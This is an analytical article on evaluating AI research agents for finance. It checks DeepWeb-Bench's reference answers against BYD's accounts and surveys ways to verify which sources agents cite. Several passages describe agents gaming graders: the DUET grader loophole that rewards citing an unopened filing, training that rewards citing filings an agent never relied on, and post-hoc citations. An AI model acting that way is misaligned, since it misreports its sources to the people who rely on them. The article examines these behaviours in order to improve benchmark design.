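If a benchmark's reference answer is wrong, as Vals AI's answer about Centene's rebates may be, an accurate agent loses credit. Outsiders can find such errors only if the designers record the documents and calculations behind each answer. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes these records for 6,400 answers about companies and industries. Readers can therefore recompute the examples in the paper, two of which don't match the company's accounts.

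### What DeepWeb-Bench records

DeepWeb-Bench has 100 tasks, each about one industry. Each task is a grid of eight companies or products and eight questions, so an agent must fill in 64 cells. Every task has the same mix of questions. The examples below come from a task on Chinese makers of electric and hybrid cars.

| Type of question | Number per task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: find a disclosed figure | 1 | How many cars did the company deliver last year? |
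| Derivation: calculate a figure from several disclosed ones | 4 | What was its gross profit per vehicle? |
| Calibration: handle conflicting or missing evidence | 1 | What do the parts of its main model cost, if any reliable source gives a breakdown? |
| Reasoning: work out a hypothetical or future result | 2 | How much of its profit do EU tariffs put at risk? |

Experts in each industry wrote the questions and answers. For each cell, they recorded the reference answer, its unit, the calculation behind it, the sources and the scoring rule. They also opened each source to check whether it supported the answer, and gave it one of four provenance levels.

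| Level | Type of source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Filings and other official disclosures | A 10-K, a prospectus, a final regulation, some company press releases |
| T2 | Research firms that publish their methods, and formal statistics | IDC, Gartner, the International Energy Agency |
| T3 | Established media and investment banks' research | Reuters, The Wall Street Journal |
| T4 | Informal or unverified sources | Personal blogs, forum posts |

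About 61% of the source records are T1, 24% are T2 and 15% are T3 or T4. The experts had to base an answer on T1 or T2 sources if any existed, but could use T3 and T4 sources for context.

Each cell also has a label for agreement between sources. "Consistent" means independent sources gave about the same figure, "divergent" means they disagreed, and "single" means the experts found only one source. For a divergent cell, the reference answer is either a range or one figure with a note that reconciles the sources.

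The average cell cites 3.2 web pages, but a whole task cites only 22 different pages. Each page therefore supports about nine of the 64 cells, so misreading one annual report could make several answers wrong.

### Scoring an answer that doesn't exist

An agent can answer with a precise figure, a range or "not available". The standard rules depend on which of these the reference answer is.

| Reference answer | Full credit | Half credit | No credit |
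|---|---|---|---|
| Precise figure | Within 10% for amounts and ratios, or 2 points for percentages | Right sign and direction but outside that margin, or within twice the margin without a calculation | Anything else |
| Range | A range that covers at least 80% of the reference range, with a method | A range that covers 30% to 80% of it, or one without a method | Less overlap, or a single number |
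| Not available | "Not available", with a reason | A wide, plausible range, with a method | Any precise figure |

Some cells have stricter rules, and the grader can also give quarter credit for a marginally relevant attempt.

One calibration cell is for Qualcomm's gross margin on the Cloud AI 100, an AI chip, in fiscal 2024. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. The reference answer is "not available" because Qualcomm doesn't report the chip as a segment. Xie and colleagues add that no authoritative research firm has published an estimate, and that Qualcomm sells too few of the chips to estimate the margin from suppliers' data.

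Claude Opus 4.7 answered "not available", gave a reason and received full credit. Qwen 3.6 Plus answered 52.3%, citing a blog post, and received no credit. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range of 40% to 55% with a method and received half credit. All three had run similar searches on similar sources, so the cell mostly tested how they handled weak evidence.

The half credit is questionable. The rule requires a range that includes the plausible values, but if nobody has published a reliable estimate, the grader has little basis for deciding which values are plausible.

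A reference answer of "not available" is also hard to prove. In this benchmark it means that no authoritative source supports a figure, so the experts must have checked every relevant source. If a Qualcomm executive gave the margin in an interview that the experts missed, an agent that found the interview would score zero. Luo and colleagues found that AI agents often described a figure as undisclosed when it was in the filing, and human experts can make the same mistake. Listing the documents the experts searched, with dates, would let others check the answer and update it if the company later discloses the figure.

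### The scores, and whether retrieval was the bottleneck

Xie and colleagues tested nine models. They replaced each model's own search tools with the same three tools, for searching the web, opening pages and reading PDFs. Each model had 30 minutes and up to 200 tool calls per task.

| Model | Overall | Retrieval | Derivation | Calibration | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest) | 33.37% | 37.84% | 32.55% | 34.16% | 32.38% |
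| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.84% | 36.52% | 30.97% | 31.14% | 31.59% |
| Kimi K2.6 (lowest) | 16.79% | 26.21% | 15.36% | 16.39% | 15.13% |
| Average of all nine | 27.17% | 32.83% | 26.10% | 27.73% | 26.19% |

Because answers can earn partial credit, a score of 33% doesn't mean a third of the answers were right. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

GPT-5.5 also graded the answers. On a sample of 200 cells, its grades agreed well with those of two human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But this comparison only checks how the grader applied the rules. If the humans used the same reference answers, they would have repeated any errors in them.

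Two people then sorted 500 failed cells by cause.

| Failure | What the agent did | Four best models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete derivation | Found the right inputs but combined them wrongly | 31% | 24% |
| Hallucinated precision | Gave a precise figure when the reference was a range or "not available" | 22% | 38% |
| Silent source choice | Found conflicting sources and used one without mentioning the conflict | 18% | 14% |
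| Scope drift | Apparently answered for the wrong period, product or part of the company | 15% | 12% |
| Retrieval gap | Didn't find an authoritative source that was publicly available | 14% | 12% |

From this, Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval isn't the bottleneck. They attribute only 12% to 14% of failures to retrieval, and more than 70% to derivation and calibration. But the two failures they name under those headings, incomplete derivation and hallucinated precision, together make up 53% of failures for the best four models and 62% for the rest. The total exceeds 70% only if silent source choice is included.

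One example of silent source choice concerns XPeng, a Chinese carmaker. Two authoritative sources gave different average selling prices because they defined the business segment differently, so the reference answer for the yearly change was a fall of 3% to 8%. MiniMax M2.7 found both sources but reported one figure without mentioning the other. This can reasonably be called a calibration error, because the agent had the evidence it needed, but it is also an error in using sources, much like quoting one of Microsoft's capital-spending figures without noting that the other includes leases. Together, silent source choice and retrieval gaps account for 32% of failures among the best four models and 26% among the others.

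The mix of questions also keeps the share of retrieval failures low, because only one cell in eight asks for a disclosed figure and most of the others give an agent a chance to go wrong in a later step. On the retrieval cells, the models averaged 32.83%, less than seven points above their average for derivation. If they could reliably find and read the right documents, they should have done much better on these cells, which need little or no calculation.

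The models may not have looked at much of the evidence. They averaged between 25 and 42 tool calls per task, less than one per cell. The reference answers for a typical task cite 22 different pages, and searching for and opening each one separately would take 44 calls. An agent might need fewer, since one search can turn up several useful pages and some figures appear in the search results. The limit of 200 calls can't have been the main obstacle, but the time limit might have been, because it allowed only 28 seconds per cell.

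The evidence supports only the claim that, on tasks made up mostly of calculations and judgments, failing to find a source was not the most common error. To measure how much retrieval limits agents' scores, researchers could give agents the pages cited in the reference records and see how much the scores rise.

### BYD's gross profit per vehicle

The failure counts can also include correct answers if the reference answers are wrong. This may have happened in the paper's main example of an incomplete derivation, a question about BYD, China's largest maker of electric and hybrid cars.

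The question asks for BYD's gross profit per vehicle. The reference answer is CNY 38,200, and answers between 35,000 and 42,000 are accepted. According to Xie and colleagues, the reference answer comes from three figures: car-segment revenue of CNY 602 billion, a gross margin of 20.2% and 4.27 million vehicles. They write that GPT-5.5 found all three but applied the margin to BYD's total revenue of CNY 777 billion. They report that its answer was 34% below the reference, and they gave it half credit.

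This account is inconsistent. Applying the same margin to a larger revenue gives a larger profit, so the mistake it describes would have made the answer too high. The three listed figures give about CNY 28,500, well below the accepted interval, while the calculation attributed to GPT-5.5 gives about CNY 36,800, inside the interval.

The listed calculation divides the whole BYD group's 2023 gross profit by the number of vehicles it sold in 2024. The CNY 602 billion is the group's 2023 revenue, which includes its business in phone parts and assembly. BYD's *Annual Report 2024* puts car-segment revenue at CNY 617.4 billion. The 20.2% margin also fits the whole group in 2023, for which BYD (2024) reported gross profit of CNY 121.8 billion on revenue of CNY 602.3 billion.

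*比亚迪2024年实现净利润402.5亿元* (黄, 2025) gives a car-segment margin of 22.31% for 2024. Applying this margin to the segment's revenue gives a gross profit of about CNY 32,300 per vehicle, an answer that would earn only half credit.

| Calculation | Gross profit per vehicle (CNY) | Inside the accepted interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs listed in the paper: 602 billion × 20.2% ÷ 4.27 million | 28,500 | No |
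| Calculation attributed to GPT-5.5: 777 billion × 20.2% ÷ 4.27 million | 36,800 | Yes |
| Car segment in 2024: 617.4 billion × 22.31% ÷ 4.27 million | 32,300 | No |
| Whole group in 2024: 151.1 billion ÷ 4.27 million | 35,400 | Yes |

Even CNY 32,300 may be slightly off for cars alone, because the segment appears to include BYD's battery and solar businesses.

The reference answer of CNY 38,200 implies a total gross profit of CNY 163 billion, more than the CNY 151 billion the whole group reported for 2024. An accounting change might explain the gap. In its 2024 report, BYD restated its 2023 gross profit from CNY 121.8 billion to 111.9 billion, a reduction equal to 1.6% of revenue. Adding back the same share of revenue for 2024 would raise the group's gross profit to about CNY 164 billion, or 38,300 per vehicle. The reference answer may therefore be the whole group's gross profit per vehicle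 on an outdated accounting basis. If this guess is right, the reference answer contains the same mistake that Xie and colleagues attribute to GPT-5.5.

The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro earned full credit for applying the margin to segment revenue. That method gives CNY 28,500 with the listed inputs and CNY 32,300 with the correct 2024 inputs, both outside the accepted interval. Either the models used other figures or the grader gave them credit they hadn't earned. The released benchmark may contain a different calculation from the one in the paper, in which case the error affects the paper's description but not the scores.

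A second BYD example has a similar problem. Its question is what share of BYD's earnings before interest and tax (EBIT) is exposed to the EU's tariff on Chinese electric cars. The reference calculation multiplies 45,000 cars by an average price of CNY 250,000 and a tariff of 17%, which gives about CNY 1.91 billion. It then divides this by an EBIT of about CNY 26 billion to get 7.3%. The reference range is 6% to 9%.

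But BYD reported a net profit of CNY 40.3 billion for 2024. Net profit is what remains after interest and tax, so EBIT should normally be higher. Dividing by CNY 40.3 billion or more gives less than 5%, below the reference range. The sources for this cell include two T1 documents (BYD's annual report and the EU regulation), and its agreement label is "consistent".

A provenance label therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. The labels describe the documents, but the errors came from choosing the wrong figures in them or combining figures that don't belong together. The benchmark's final audit was supposed to check that each calculation was consistent, including the time periods it used, but these examples passed.

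Two examples about the same company can't show how common such errors are among 6,400 cells. Rechecking a random sample of cells against the original filings would give an estimate. Even a low error rate could affect the ranking, because GPT-5.5's 1.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 equals about 98 fully credited cells. Still, these errors were found only because Xie and colleagues published their inputs. If they had given only the answer of CNY 38,200, a reader might have assumed that it was based on another definition of profit.

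### What the levels leave out

BYD's 2023 annual report is a T1 source even when the question is about 2024, because a level describes the type of document, not whether it suits the question.

The levels also don't show whether a figure is still current. BYD's 2023 gross margin was 20.2% in one annual report and 18.58% in the next, after the restatement, but both reports are T1. A 10-K would also still be T1 if the company later withdrew it under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K.

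T1 includes press releases whose figures are subject to securities law, so an unaudited earnings release gets the same label as an audited annual report. If a release gives both GAAP and non-GAAP profit, as Microsoft's does, a reader can't tell from the T1 label which one a reference answer uses.

If a 10-K and a blog give the same number, Xie and colleagues assign it the 10-K's level. That makes sense for an exact copy, but if the blog rounded the number or changed its description from "net revenue" to "sales", the copy may no longer answer the same question as the original.

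A benchmark that ranks sources only by level would put Wirecard's false accounts at T1 and the Financial Times stories that exposed them at T3. Xie and colleagues say the levels record provenance, not quality, but they tell the experts to prefer T1 and T2, so the levels influence the answers.

They acknowledge another bias, toward places with strict disclosure rules. They suggest adding filings with China's and India's securities regulators to T1 in future versions. Until then, two equally careful annual reports could get different levels because of where the companies are listed.

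A benchmark could easily fill some of these gaps by recording, next to each input, its period, the part of the company it covers, its accounting basis and whether the company has since restated it. For the BYD question, the first two entries would have been "2023" and "whole group", and a reviewer could have seen at once that neither matched the question.

### When two sources count as one

A benchmark can also check its reference answers by requiring a second source. *FINDEEPRESEARCH* (Zhu, Ng and colleagues, 2025) did this for a benchmark in which agents write research reports on 64 companies in eight stock markets. Each report has 247 graded items, or 15,808 in all, and the best agent scored 37.9 out of 100.

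Language models drafted the reference reports from databases, annual reports and news. Several models answered each item, and the most common answer went into the draft. Financial experts then checked the drafts in two rounds, first section by section and then as whole reports. Important data, such as financial tables, ratios and share prices, entered the benchmark only if at least two independent sources supported it. If the sources disagreed, an expert decided.

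This rule is good for catching copying errors. If Yahoo Finance has a digit wrong and Bloomberg doesn't, an expert will notice the difference. The rule is less effective for catching errors in the original document. Zhu and colleagues drew on financial databases, company websites and finance portals, all of which usually take a company's annual revenue from its own accounts. If the accounts are wrong, these sources will probably all contain the same error.

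News reports can also share a single origin. China Daily (2025) carried a Xinhua story that gave BYD's 2024 revenue as CNY 777.1 billion. Shenzhen Government Online published nearly the same text, with a photo credited to Xinhua, and both pages attribute the figure to BYD's annual report. A benchmark that counts publishers would record two sources, or three with the annual report, but the figure has only one origin, BYD. The article by 黄 has its own wording but also relies on the annual report, so it doesn't add a second origin.

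The difference matters because independent checks are much stronger than repeated ones. Suppose each of two sources has a 5% chance of giving a wrong figure. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, and even then they would seldom give the same wrong figure. If the second source copies the first, the chance stays at about 5%.

Each cell in DeepWeb-Bench cites an average of 2.4 publishers, which Xie and colleagues describe as independent. But when a figure comes from a company's accounts, all of those publishers could have taken it from the same filing. A benchmark could instead record where each page's figure came from and count the original sources. When a page doesn't name its source, identical wording or rounding can reveal that it copied the figure from another page.

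Most figures in a company's accounts have only one origin, because only the company has the underlying records. The best check is often to have a second person redo the calculation from the filing without seeing the first answer. For instance, dividing BYD's total gross profit by its number of vehicles would have shown that CNY 38,200 was too high for the car business alone. Data centers are easier to check independently, because an error in a permit is unlikely to also appear in a satellite image.

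A strict two-source rule also limits what a benchmark can ask. Many line items, such as the ten theater systems in Imax's backlog, may appear only in a company's own documents. A benchmark that excludes them for lack of a second source will contain mostly widely published figures and make news reports and aggregators look more complete than they are. DeepWeb-Bench handles this better by keeping such answers and labeling them "single".

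The two-source rule would not have prevented the BYD error either. Many sources confirm that BYD's revenue was CNY 602 billion in 2023, but they cannot show whether that was the right figure to use.

### Disputed reference answers

Reference answers can be disputed even when each one comes from a particular cell in a source document, as in Kim and Huang's FinRetrieval. Primer, which sells AI tools for finance, reports in *From 90% to 100%* (2026) that it ran its own agent on 289 of the 500 questions and found some reference answers it considers wrong, of which it gives three examples.

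| Company | Primer's objection |
|---|---|
| Planet Labs, a satellite company | The question seems to use the wrong fiscal period, and the filing supports a forecast of −$36 million, not −$39 million |
| Ferguson, a building-supplies distributor | The benchmark expects British pounds, but the filing gives the tax adjustment in US dollars |
| Winnebago, a maker of recreational vehicles | The benchmark counts too little of the dealers' inventory, which totals 20,812 when it includes both towable and motorized vehicles |

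All three objections are plausible. Daloopa's fiscal-year labels, which misled agents in Kim and Huang's tests, could also explain the Planet Labs dispute, because Planet Labs' fiscal year ends on January 31. For Winnebago, the right answer depends on whether the question asks about one type of vehicle or all of them. But these are Primer's own readings of the filings, and each answer Primer overturns raises its agent's score.

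After these corrections, Primer gave its agent a score of 289 out of 289. Primer describes the three cases as representative of a small number of disputes but doesn't say how many there were. With at least three disputes, the agent matched the original reference answers on at most 286 questions, or 99%.

The method can also miss errors. Primer describes investigating cases where its agent disagreed with the benchmark. If both made the same mistake, such as using the wrong fiscal year, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have checked the filing. Reviewers could catch some of these errors by also checking a random sample of the answers that matched. For disputed answers, someone outside both companies could compare the agent's and the benchmark's answers with the filing without knowing which was which.

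## How can a benchmark check the sources an agent relied on?

To check which sources an agent relied on, a benchmark has to examine the agent's citations and its log, which records what it searched for and what text came back. A benchmark that grades only answers, even against a carefully sourced reference answer, gives full credit for a correct number even if the agent took it from a blog or cited a 10-Q it never opened.

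The checks below run from weakest to strongest. Each can catch a problem that the ones above it miss.

| Check | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|
| The cited page exists | The page may not contain the figure |
| The page supports the figure | The page may be a poor copy of the original |
| The page is the best available source | The agent may never have opened it |
| The log shows the figure in text retrieved from that page | The agent may have taken the figure from somewhere else anyway |

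### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents look up ten figures about the invented software company and its new data center. Every detail in this example is hypothetical.

| Figure | Best source | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10-Q | Right, from the 10-Q | Right, from an aggregator |
| Operating profit | 10-Q | Right, from the 10-Q | Right, from an aggregator |
| Database revenue | 10-Q | Right, from the 10-Q | Right, from a blog, but cites the 10-Q |
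| Security revenue | 10-Q | Right, from the 10-Q | Right, from a blog, but cites the 10-Q |
| Cash spent on equipment | 10-Q | Right, from the 10-Q | Wrong: a news story's total, which includes leases |
| New finance leases | 10-Q | Wrong: the nine-month amount, from the 10-Q | Wrong: an aggregator's misprint |
| Customers' total spending | News interview | Wrong: gives revenue, from the 10-Q | Right, from the interview |
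| Next quarter's revenue forecast | Earnings release | Right, from the release | Right, from a news story |
| Number of generators | Air permit | Right, from the permit | Right, but cites a home page that doesn't give it |
| Generators' total capacity | Air permit | Right, from the permit | Right, but cites a dead link |

Both agents get eight figures right. The other scores count all ten figures, including the wrong ones.

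| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Cited page exists | 100% | 90% |
| Cited page supports the figure | 80% | 70% |
| Cited page is the best available source | 90% | 30% |
| Log shows the figure in text from the cited page | 100% | 60% |
| Figure taken from the best available source | 90% | 10% |

The agents score almost the same on citation support. Agent B's misprinted lease figure counts as supported because the aggregator prints that number. The share of figures taken from the best source separates the agents clearly, but only if the benchmark uses the log. Without the log, Agent B would get credit for the two figures it took from a blog and attributed to the 10-Q, and would score 30%.

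Agent A's errors show why source scores can't replace accuracy. It read the wrong column of the right document, and it used a filing for a question that only the interview could answer. A benchmark should report source scores and accuracy separately, because a combined score would hide both errors.

### Does the cited page exist?

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a program that requests each web address a model cites. If the request fails, the program looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy means the page once existed. If there is no copy, the model probably invented the address.

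Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% were probably made up. Google's deep research agent had the highest rates of both and cited the most links, about 113 per question. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's agent failed, but roughly two-thirds of those had once worked. These were 2025 products, so the rates may have changed.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same method and cautions that a missing archive copy makes it likely, but not certain, that the agent invented the citation. For example, if a county agency moves a data-center permit PDF that the archive never saved, a correct citation to the old address will look invented.

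Dead links are fairly easy to prevent. When Rao and colleagues gave three models the checking program as a tool, the share of failed links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. Another 10–20% of links remained unclassified, mostly because sites blocked the program or required payment. As more agents check their own links, this test will probably no longer show differences between them.

### Does the page support the claim?

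A cited page is often relevant but doesn't support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited answers to research questions. A program paired each claim with its link and fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of claims, depending on the model.

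The method may understate support because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even those the model may not have meant it to cover. For the relevance check, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, about two printed pages. A support check with the same limit would reject almost any figure from the notes of a 10-K, which come much later in the filing.

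When the researchers let the models make up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suspect that the models had too much material to keep track of. If so, an agent that keeps searching until it finds a filing might attribute more of its other figures to the wrong pages, though the study didn't separate filings from other sources.

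The judges also make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with deliberate errors. One claim called a Taylor series a finite sum, but the textbook it cited defines it as an infinite sum. The judges' agreement with human-reviewed labels on factual support ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

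The best judge had an F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines the share of good citations that a judge accepts with the share of accepted citations that are good. If the judge wrongly accepted as many citations as it wrongly rejected, a quarter of those it accepted would be bad. The test was unusually hard because fewer than a fifth of the claims had support, so a judge would probably do better on ordinary answers. The differences between the judges were too small to rank them, and the most expensive ones had no clear advantage. A benchmark can therefore use a cheap judge, but people should check a sample of its decisions.

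Benchmarks also differ in how they treat pages that won't open. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a financial benchmark from a group of banks and universities, counts them as unsupported. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) put them in a separate category for insufficient material. The separate category is fairer for comparing news reports with filings, because newspapers often have paywalls and EDGAR doesn't. In *CompareDR*, the judge also decides separately whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the claim is true, and support from other sources doesn't make up for a bad citation.

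### Is it the best available source?

Perplexity, which sells a research agent, built *DRACO* (2026) from its users' requests. The benchmark has 100 tasks and 3,934 grading criteria, which experts wrote with AI assistance. An average task has 39 criteria, about five of which concern citing primary sources. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The weights of the citation criteria range from +10 for desirable citations to −150 for the most serious faults.

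Scores on the citation criteria ranged from 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.6% for Perplexity's agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Perplexity's agent also ranked first overall. The benchmark was made from Perplexity users' requests, which could have favored its agent, but the company sampled requests that had gone badly for users, and experts revised the criteria when its agent scored above 90%.

DRACO scores depend heavily on the judge, so they are hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used. Perplexity's best overall score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems keep the same order across judges, but the full ranking is less stable than *DRACO* describes. Lower down, OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by five points with the Gemini judge and lost by nine with the Claude judge.

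A criterion that requires the answer to name a particular filing is more precise than a general grade for using trustworthy websites. But if the judge sees only the answer, an agent can meet the criterion by naming a filing it never opened.

Other benchmarks grade sources more broadly. Li and colleagues give 10% of a report's score to citation support, 10% to the authority and timeliness of its sources, and 80% to experts' criteria for the analysis. An agent with terrible sources could directly lose at most 10 points. Their measure of authority mixes major financial media with official institutions, as do the trust groups in the JPMorganChase benchmark.

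*SourceBench*, by Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), grades cited pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the website's authority. The researchers collected 3,996 sources from 12 AI models and search tools. On average, their AI grader's scores differed from the mean of two graduate students' scores by 0.41 points on authority and 0.91 on freshness. The researchers measured these differences on 45 pages they had also used to tune the grader, so it may do worse on new pages. One of the researchers works for GenseeAI, whose search tool ranked third.

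The weakness on freshness is a problem for company accounts, because companies restate figures.

Benchmarks also need to score source quality separately from citation support. *DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source agents and found that Smolagents Open Deep Research had the best sources. But it rarely linked its claims to particular sources, so it scored only 4.78 for citation integrity, compared with 58.15 for factuality. Without those links, a reader would have to search the whole source list to check one number.

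For questions about single figures, the best approach is probably to name the right document in advance. *Dr. Bench* (2025) similarly gives each of its 214 tasks a list of trustworthy links. A benchmark that already records the documents behind its reference answers could use them as its list of accepted sources. It would also need to accept equivalents, such as an earnings release that contains the same table as the 10-Q, and update the list when a company restates a figure.

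### Did the agent read the figure there?

A grader needs the agent's log to check which sources the agent relied on. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method that collects everything an agent received and wrote, then checks whether the output is faithful to what the agent received and keeps the right citations. When several agents share the work, running this check on each one can show which agent changed a figure or lost its source.

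Searching the log for the digits in an answer can miss the right source or credit the wrong one. The same amount may appear as "$2.14 billion" in the answer and "2,137" in a table of millions, and a matching number may sit under the wrong heading. A figure can also appear in a search snippet when the agent never opened the page. A grader should record whether the figure came from a snippet or a page, and compare its label and period with the question. A log can also reveal another failure, identified by Yu and colleagues, in which an agent retrieves useful evidence and then ignores it.

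### Instructions that agents wrote for themselves

In *DUET*, Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent and its grader could improve together. They kept the models fixed and had one AI agent rewrite the instructions of two others: a solver, which answers questions, and a grader, which scores the answers. In the main experiments, all three ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

For financial questions, both sets of instructions started empty. In each round, the solver answered several questions, and the grader scored and criticized the answers. The third agent then studied the results and revised one set, alternating between the grader's and the solver's. After the first revision of each set, a limit on the number of edits kept the changes small. The third agent never saw reference answers, although the researchers used a few labeled questions to choose the best version.

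On 100 held-out financial questions, the solver's average score rose from 92.8% to 96.5%. Two methods that improved the solver but left the grader unchanged reached 94.0% and 94.4%. Another language model assigned the scores, which average seven qualities, including clarity, structure and citations. The gain therefore doesn't show that the solver got more figures right or used more filings.

The grader's test bears more directly on sources. Gao and colleagues built 78 pairs of answers in which the worse answer had more citations, a pattern they call "citation theater". On these pairs, the grader's agreement with the benchmark's preferences rose from 67.9% to 75.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Extra citations may still have misled the grader in some of the pairs.

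The solver's final instructions are to prefer company filings and official disclosures to aggregators and blogs, to list the figures it needs, and to record each figure with the page where it appeared. The solver must not cite a page it couldn't read, and the instructions include the line "Do not claim a verification you did not perform."

According to the instructions, the solver's tool often returned 10-Ks and 10-Qs from EDGAR as unreadable code or a fragment of the cover page, while press releases came back as normal text. The instructions therefore direct the solver to earnings releases and newswires when it can't read a filing. This is sensible for headline revenue but riskier for capital spending or partner sales, where the accounting basis matters.

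The grader's instructions have a loophole. Under them, an answer that relies on an aggregator where it needed a primary source should score 5 or 6 out of 10. An answer that cites the correct filing can score 7 or 8 even if the text failed to load, as long as the figure is plausible, consistent with the rest of the answer and marked as unverified. An agent could therefore take a number from an aggregator, cite the filing it had failed to open, mark the number as unverified and score higher than an agent that cited the aggregator honestly. The solver's instructions forbid this, but a different solver might learn to do it.

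### Changing the document

Even a complete log can't prove that an agent used what it read. A model may produce the answer from its training and cite a suitable page afterwards. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes this failure as naming a real and accurate authority that the verdict doesn't depend on. To detect it, researchers have to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes.

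In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a question and five passages. The model answered and cited a passage for each sentence. They then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited and asked the question again.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

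The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these did about as badly. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of seven points or more, so rewarding accuracy alone evidently didn't make these agents' citations much more faithful.

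Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need a control. In another version, they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage again 79% to 90% of the time, but without the added words, it cited the passage every time. The high rate came from choosing passages the model already cited, not from the added words.

The results call for some caution because the added words gave the cartoon passage a little real support for the claim, so moving the citation had some basis. The model was also small and couldn't search. But a similar error could easily occur with company figures, because dozens of pages may repeat the same sentence about revenue.

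A benchmark can check whether an agent's answer depends on a piece of evidence by removing that evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) did this with an agent that interprets images. In 77 cases where the agent had adopted part of an image as evidence, covering that part made its performance significantly worse.

None of these studies replaced a filing with a news report. For company figures, a researcher could save every page an agent might open and change one number in the saved 10-Q, say from $2,137 million to $2,173 million. If the answer changes to $2,173 million, the agent relied on the 10-Q. If it stays at $2,137 million, the agent may have used its memory or another page, or it may have noticed the conflict and sensibly trusted the other sources, so the researcher would also have to read the log. The researcher could run the agent several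 times with the original document to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

Deleting the 10-Q and running the agent again would test only whether the agent needed the filing. If the agent then finds the same figure in the earnings release, it did not need the 10-Q, but it may still have used it in the first run.

### Problems with rewarding sources

If a benchmark rewards citations to filings, developers may train agents to cite filings they didn't rely on. The benchmark can prevent the simplest form of this by scoring the share of figures that come from the best source instead of the number of filings cited. It can prevent another form by penalizing citations to pages the agent didn't read.

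An agent could still find a number on a blog, open the 10-Q and never look at the table that contains it. Its log would then include the figure in text from the right document. Denying credit because the blog came first would also punish an agent that found the number in the news and carefully confirmed it in the filing, which is good research. A benchmark can tell the two agents apart by changing the number in the filing, because only the agent that checked is likely to notice. This test takes too many resources to run on every answer, but a benchmark could run it on a random sample.

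Errors by the judge can make gaming worse. Leung and colleagues found that judges with similar overall scores could differ considerably in how often they accepted bad citations. If developers train an agent with a judge that often accepts bad citations, the training will reward the agent for producing them.

If a benchmark favors filings, agents can also learn to ignore good reporting, such as the newspaper stories about Wirecard. Its designers can avoid this by choosing the best source for each question separately, as in the example of customers' total spending, and by including enough questions whose answers appear only in the news. For disputed facts, full credit should require both the official figure and the report that challenges it.

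A live page may change between the agent's visit and the grader's. If an aggregator replaces last quarter's revenue with this quarter's, a correct citation will look false. The benchmark should therefore save the text the agent received, with the time, and grade against that copy. The grader in *DUET* works from such a record. Saved copies also let other researchers repeat the grading, although copyright may prevent a benchmark from publishing copies of news stories.

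### Tracing a news story back to its filing

When an agent cites a figure from a news story, it may be useful for a benchmark to check whether the figure came from a filing. Checking thousands of citations by hand would be slow. A test at Santa Clara University gives some idea of whether a language model could do it.

Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026) describe the test in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*. Trained students read 43 news stories and marked about 645 statements that reporters had attributed to a source. For each statement, they recorded the source's type, name and title, and the reporter's explanation of why the source was relevant. Thirteen models then tried to do the same.

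In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (2026), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83.7% on finding attributed statements, 88.6% on identifying the type of source and 79.9% on identifying the source's name. If its errors were independent, and the last two scores covered only statements it had found, it would have gotten all three right for about 59% of statements. No model scored above 56.2% on the reporter's explanation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

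These scores cover only the first step in checking a source. "Document" is one of the source types, but the name recorded for a document is its author or publisher, so the label "Microsoft" doesn't show whether the document is a 10-Q or a press release, or which quarter it covers. To trace a figure, a program would still have to find the filing, locate the line item and check the period and accounting basis. The stories also came mostly from local and general news outlets, whose attributions are more likely to point to an interview than to a company's accounts.

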